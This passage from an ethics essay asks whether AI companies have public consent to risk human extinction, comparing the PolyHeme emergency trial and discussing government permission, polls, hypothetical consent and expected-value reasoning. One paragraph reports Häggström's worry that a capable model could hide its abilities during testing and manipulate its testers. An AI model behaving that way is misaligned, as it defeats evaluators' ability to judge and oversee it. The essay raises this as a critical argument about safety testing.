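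The hospital stage was the hardest to defend, because it delayed a treatment that doctors knew could save lives. Proto (2006) quoted the lawyer Leonard Glantz, who asked whether it was ethical to replace such a treatment with an unproven one without consent. Roger Lewis, a doctor, had chaired the safety board of an earlier trial of a different blood substitute, and in 1998 the board recommended stopping that trial after more patients died. He still defended research without consent in general, arguing that rejecting all such research would condemn future patients to today's treatments.

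Hospitals held public meetings before they started the PolyHeme trial. Most attendees at Duke University approved, according to Duke Health's *PolyHeme Trial to Begin Monday at Duke University Hospital*. Anyone who wanted to stay out of the trial could write, phone or email for a bracelet that told ambulance crews not to enrol them. VCU News (2006) reported that about 50 people in the Richmond area of Virginia opted out. Bioethics Today's *A Bloody Mess* complained that the trial had caught the community off guard.

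Within 30 days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group had died, compared with 9.6% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that patients given PolyHeme had more adverse events, but thought its benefits outweighed its risks when blood was needed but unavailable. The FDA declined to approve PolyHeme in 2009.

People in Richmond without a bracelet had not necessarily accepted the trial, as a survey from a later trial, in which air ambulances carried plasma, suggests. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* reports interviews with 93 patients and relatives. None had heard about the trial through the public announcements, and none knew that they could have opted out. When the interviewers explained the option, 8.6% said they would have used it. If the same share of the world's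 people refused a risk, 688 million would refuse instead of 8,000.

The survey also supports the view that consent matters less than its defenders claim. About 90% of respondents were glad to have been in the trial, and 88% agreed with their enrolment without consent. People may well forgive someone who tried to save them when they couldn't speak. But the trial exposed participants to a risk because they were already in danger, and the researchers could ask their opinion afterwards, which nobody could do after an extinction.

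### The safeguards AI lacks

The medical exception to consent for unconscious patients came with many conditions, and AI development in late 2026 met few of them. This weakens the argument a developer might make that AI should have its own exception because asking eight billion people is as impractical as asking an unconscious patient.

| Safeguard | Emergency research | AI development in late 2026 |
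|---|---|---|
| Independent approval | An ethics board must approve the trial first | No outside body has to approve an American company's plan to train a more capable model |
| Earlier studies | Animal and other studies must support a direct benefit to the patients | Companies test their models, but nobody can yet test how superintelligence would behave |
| Consultation | Researchers must discuss the trial with the affected communities | Companies talk to officials and experts, but need not consult the public |
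| Disclosure beforehand | Researchers must announce the plans, risks and expected benefits | Leaders give general warnings, usually without plans for a particular model |
| Independent monitoring | A separate committee must oversee the trial | Outside evaluators and auditors work mainly under voluntary arrangements |
| Disclosure of results | Researchers must publish the results | Companies publish reports on many of the models they release |
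| A way out | Patients can leave once they are able to choose | Nobody can leave |

The companies are not at fault for the last row as they are for the others, because no developer can offer people a way to opt out of the risk of extinction. But when people can't opt out, the other safeguards matter more.

Häggström doubts that testing can show that a model is safe. Testers can't try every situation the model will meet after release, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities during the test. A company also has to run the model to test it, so a model that was good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers. He concludes that companies should have to demonstrate that the risk is small before they proceed, and that they have failed to do so.

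The comparison with an unconscious patient also fails because the public, unlike the patient, can vote, protest and answer questions. And the medical exception covers only people who already need urgent help. A man dying of motor neurone disease might say he is one of them, and he may have good reason to want faster AI research. But a healthy nurse in Leeds is not, and would be joining the experiment so that other people might benefit.

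### Whether governments have given permission

Collective authorisation would not need everybody's agreement. If a town votes to build a flood wall, residents who voted against it still have to pay their share, because they had a fair chance to persuade the others and the council had the authority to decide.

Governments have heard the warnings about extinction and have let AI development continue, which a defender of the companies could treat as permission. Free societies normally allow whatever they haven't prohibited, so a baker doesn't need a vote in Parliament before she opens a shop. On this view, legislators know what AI companies are doing and could stop them, so if they don't, the companies are entitled to assume that the public's representatives have weighed the danger and accepted it.

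But free societies require permission for some activities. An engineer needs a licence to open a nuclear power station, and an official who never answers his application has not granted one. A government would have to decide, among other things, whether superintelligence should be legal until somebody bans it or illegal until somebody approves it.

Inaction is also poor evidence that representatives have accepted the risk. In the United States a committee chairman can decline to schedule a vote on a bill, 41 of the 100 senators can usually block it, and the president can veto it, so a ban could fail even with majority support in Congress. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence never reached a vote in 2026, so senators did not have to say whether they accepted the danger. A vote to reject the bill after hearings and a public debate would have been better evidence that they did.

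The voluntary White House accord between Trump and six technology companies was a government action, and it may make people safer if the companies keep their word. But no legislature voted on it, and nobody can enforce it in court. Promising to take precautions also isn't the same as asking the public's permission for whatever danger remains.

### People who have no vote

Even a clear decision by Congress would leave out most of the people in danger. The United States has about 340 million people, or 4% of the world's population. The other 96% can lobby their own governments, which can regulate the sale of American AI within their borders but can't stop a training run in California.

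Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. The briefing took the warning to governments whose citizens have no vote in American elections, but it was still closer to what the FDA calls informing officials than to consulting the people affected. If the council tried to do more, any of its five permanent members could veto a binding resolution, using the kind of individual veto that Hansson thought unworkable. Those members include the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based.

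About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and they can't vote anywhere that matters to this decision. Parents decide for their children in many other matters, including surgery, but a parent who agrees to an operation is supposed to be acting for that child's benefit. She can't agree to it because it would help somebody else's child or make money for the hospital.

Future people can't consent to anything. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that the principle of informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict heritable genetic changes. This seems right about consent, but a person can have duties to people who can't consent. Someone who buries a bomb under a school playground wrongs the child it injures twenty years later, even though she had not been born when he buried it.

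Extinction is an unusual case because the people who would have lived afterwards would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong such people. A representative for future generations could still argue for keeping their existence possible, but nobody could claim that those generations had agreed to the risk.

### What people say they want

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published the Superintelligence Statement, which would make the public's permission necessary. The signatories, including Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably.

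The signatories did not define strong public buy-in. It could mean 51% in a poll, two-thirds in a referendum, or a treaty, and the public could be Americans or everyone in the world. Their demand is still useful because it puts the burden of winning agreement on the people who want to build the technology. If the public said nothing, the ban would stay in place, so silence could not be mistaken for agreement.

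Häggström cites polls as evidence of a "silent majority", at least in the West, for slowing the race to superintelligence. In January 2025, YouGov polled more than 2,300 British adults for Control AI, a campaign group, and 60% favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

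Both groups want strict limits on AI, so a company could reasonably ask how they chose their questions. The American figure also combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence under the right conditions. It is easy to favour a ban when a pollster hasn't mentioned its possible drawbacks, such as a delayed cancer treatment.

These polls can't give or withhold permission, but they are evidence against a developer who claims that the public has silently agreed.

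### What people would agree to

Perhaps developers don't need anyone's actual consent. Philosophers who use hypothetical consent ask what people would accept if they chose rationally and under fair conditions, such as not knowing who they would turn out to be. Suppose such people had to choose between a world without advanced AI and one in which AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise makes life better.

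The answer depends on how they deal with risk. Let the value of a life without AI be 1, the value of extinction 0 and the value of a life improved by AI *b*. The economist John Harsanyi thought that rational people would choose whatever is best on average. They would therefore accept AI if

0.9 × *b* > 1,

which means that life would have to improve by a little over 11%. John Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of their society should make the worst outcome as good as possible. If they applied the same rule here, they would refuse AI, however large the benefits, as long as the alternative was better than extinction.

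Hansson concluded from the debate between them that no single rule for decisions under risk has everyone's support. If a philosopher gets agreement by giving all the imaginary people the same rule, that rule determines the answer and their consent adds nothing. Wong raised a similar problem about values. People disagree deeply about what makes a good life, so it is hard to describe conditions for the choice that all of them could accept.

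Warnings matter little on this view, since the philosopher stipulates what the imaginary people know. Real people's responses to warnings may still help him describe the imaginary people accurately. If most people who heard that the odds of extinction were one in ten wanted to stop, it would be harder to insist that rational people would carry on.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own solution starts with a right not to be put at risk by others. The right can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive a car, so he asked what would justify overriding it.

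Hansson rejected the idea that a larger benefit to somebody else is enough to justify putting a person at risk. In one example, a factory has a gas leak. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, while releasing the gas means 10. Hansson thought a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it might be unfair to put so much of the danger on one person.

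But Hansson also rejected a rule that each risk must benefit the person who faces it. You gain nothing when a stranger drives through your town, but you gain from a system in which everyone may drive. You may live near a factory whose products you never buy, while other people live near the factories that supply you. Hansson's final rule allows people to put someone at risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He required the system to be equitable because it could otherwise protect everyone else while leaving its poorest workers barely better off than they would be outside society.

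This is the most attractive alternative to consent, because it requires a justification to each person. It doesn't rule out AI, since the system might work to every person's advantage if the risk of extinction were tiny and better medicine reached everyone.

A 10% risk of extinction is much harder to justify to everyone, because it could be worth taking for the old but not for the young. Suppose the risk falls within the next ten years and AI also halves every other risk of death in that time. A woman of 85 may have about a 70% chance of dying within ten years without AI. With AI, her chance falls to 10% + 90% × 35%, or about 42%, so she gains. A ten-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.2% chance of dying before she is 20. With AI, it rises to about 10.1%, roughly fifty times as high. Later benefits might make up for this, but they would have to be enormous.

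The exchange is also one-sided. Drivers endanger each other, but the nurse in Leeds can't endanger AI executives in return. The executives and their investors may become extremely rich, while a farmer in Kenya runs the same risk for a much smaller share of the gains. The executives also risk their own lives, which matters, but unlike the nurse and the farmer, they chose to take that risk.

Hansson held that a good enough justification overrides a person's right without cancelling it. On that view, someone who justifiably endangers others may still owe them something. A driver who crosses your lawn to avoid a child, for example, should pay for the damage. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. Developers could instead pay people in advance, perhaps through a share of their profits, much as employers pay more for dangerous work, but workers can turn down a dangerous job, while the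 public has no such choice about this risk.

On Hansson's view, warnings are useful because people who don't know about a risk can't propose better terms or judge whether the system treats them fairly. A warning that included the expected benefits and their recipients would help people more than an estimate of the chance of extinction.

### Whether the benefits are enough

The simplest defence of AI development is that an action is permissible if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. This defence requires neither consent nor fairness to each person. Musk comes close to it when he says that the good scenario outweighs the bad.

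Häggström considers a risk far smaller than those company leaders mention. If releasing a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. The same multiplication can be used to count refusals. He doesn't treat the figure as decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to handle tiny chances of enormous harm, but he thinks anyone deciding whether to take such a risk must give it very serious weight.

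A 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. That doesn't by itself defeat the case for AI, since about 60 million people die every year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, it would save 800 million lives in a little over 13 years. Someone who believed this might think that delaying AI would be worse than taking the risk.

The same reasoning gives that person a strong argument for caution. If a delay could reduce the risk from 10% to 5%, it would save 400 million lives in expectation, which is nearly seven years of deaths from all causes. A pause of up to that length would therefore be worthwhile even if AI could prevent every death. If AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even delay would be about 67 years. These figures exclude future generations. Häggström notes that, on a conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people, even a one-in-a-million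 risk would mean 10 billion lives lost in expectation. He considers that argument unnecessary, because the people already alive are reason enough to act.

Some supporters of AI would set a limit on the risk instead. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI, and he puts his own at 2%. He argues that AI might save humanity from the many other dangers it faces. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49%.

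Hansson's more basic objection is that extinction can happen only once, so there is no long run in which later successes make up for it. Expected values are a good guide to seat-belt laws because a country has so many road accidents that actual deaths come close to the expected number. If a law reduces expected deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year. Without a long run, we lose the usual reason for thinking that a large enough benefit must justify the risk. The probability still matters, since a 1% risk is plainly better than a 10% one.

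Economists sometimes defend a policy by arguing that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do so. No one could compensate the victims of extinction, because no one would be left to give or receive the money. AI may create plenty of wealth to share if it goes well, but then there would be no deaths from extinction to compensate.

For someone who cares only about expected benefits, a warning is worth giving if it leads to better precautions or persuades governments to slow a dangerous race. The fear it causes counts against it. It makes no difference whether the people who hear the warning agree to the risk, except that angry people may vote to stop the project.
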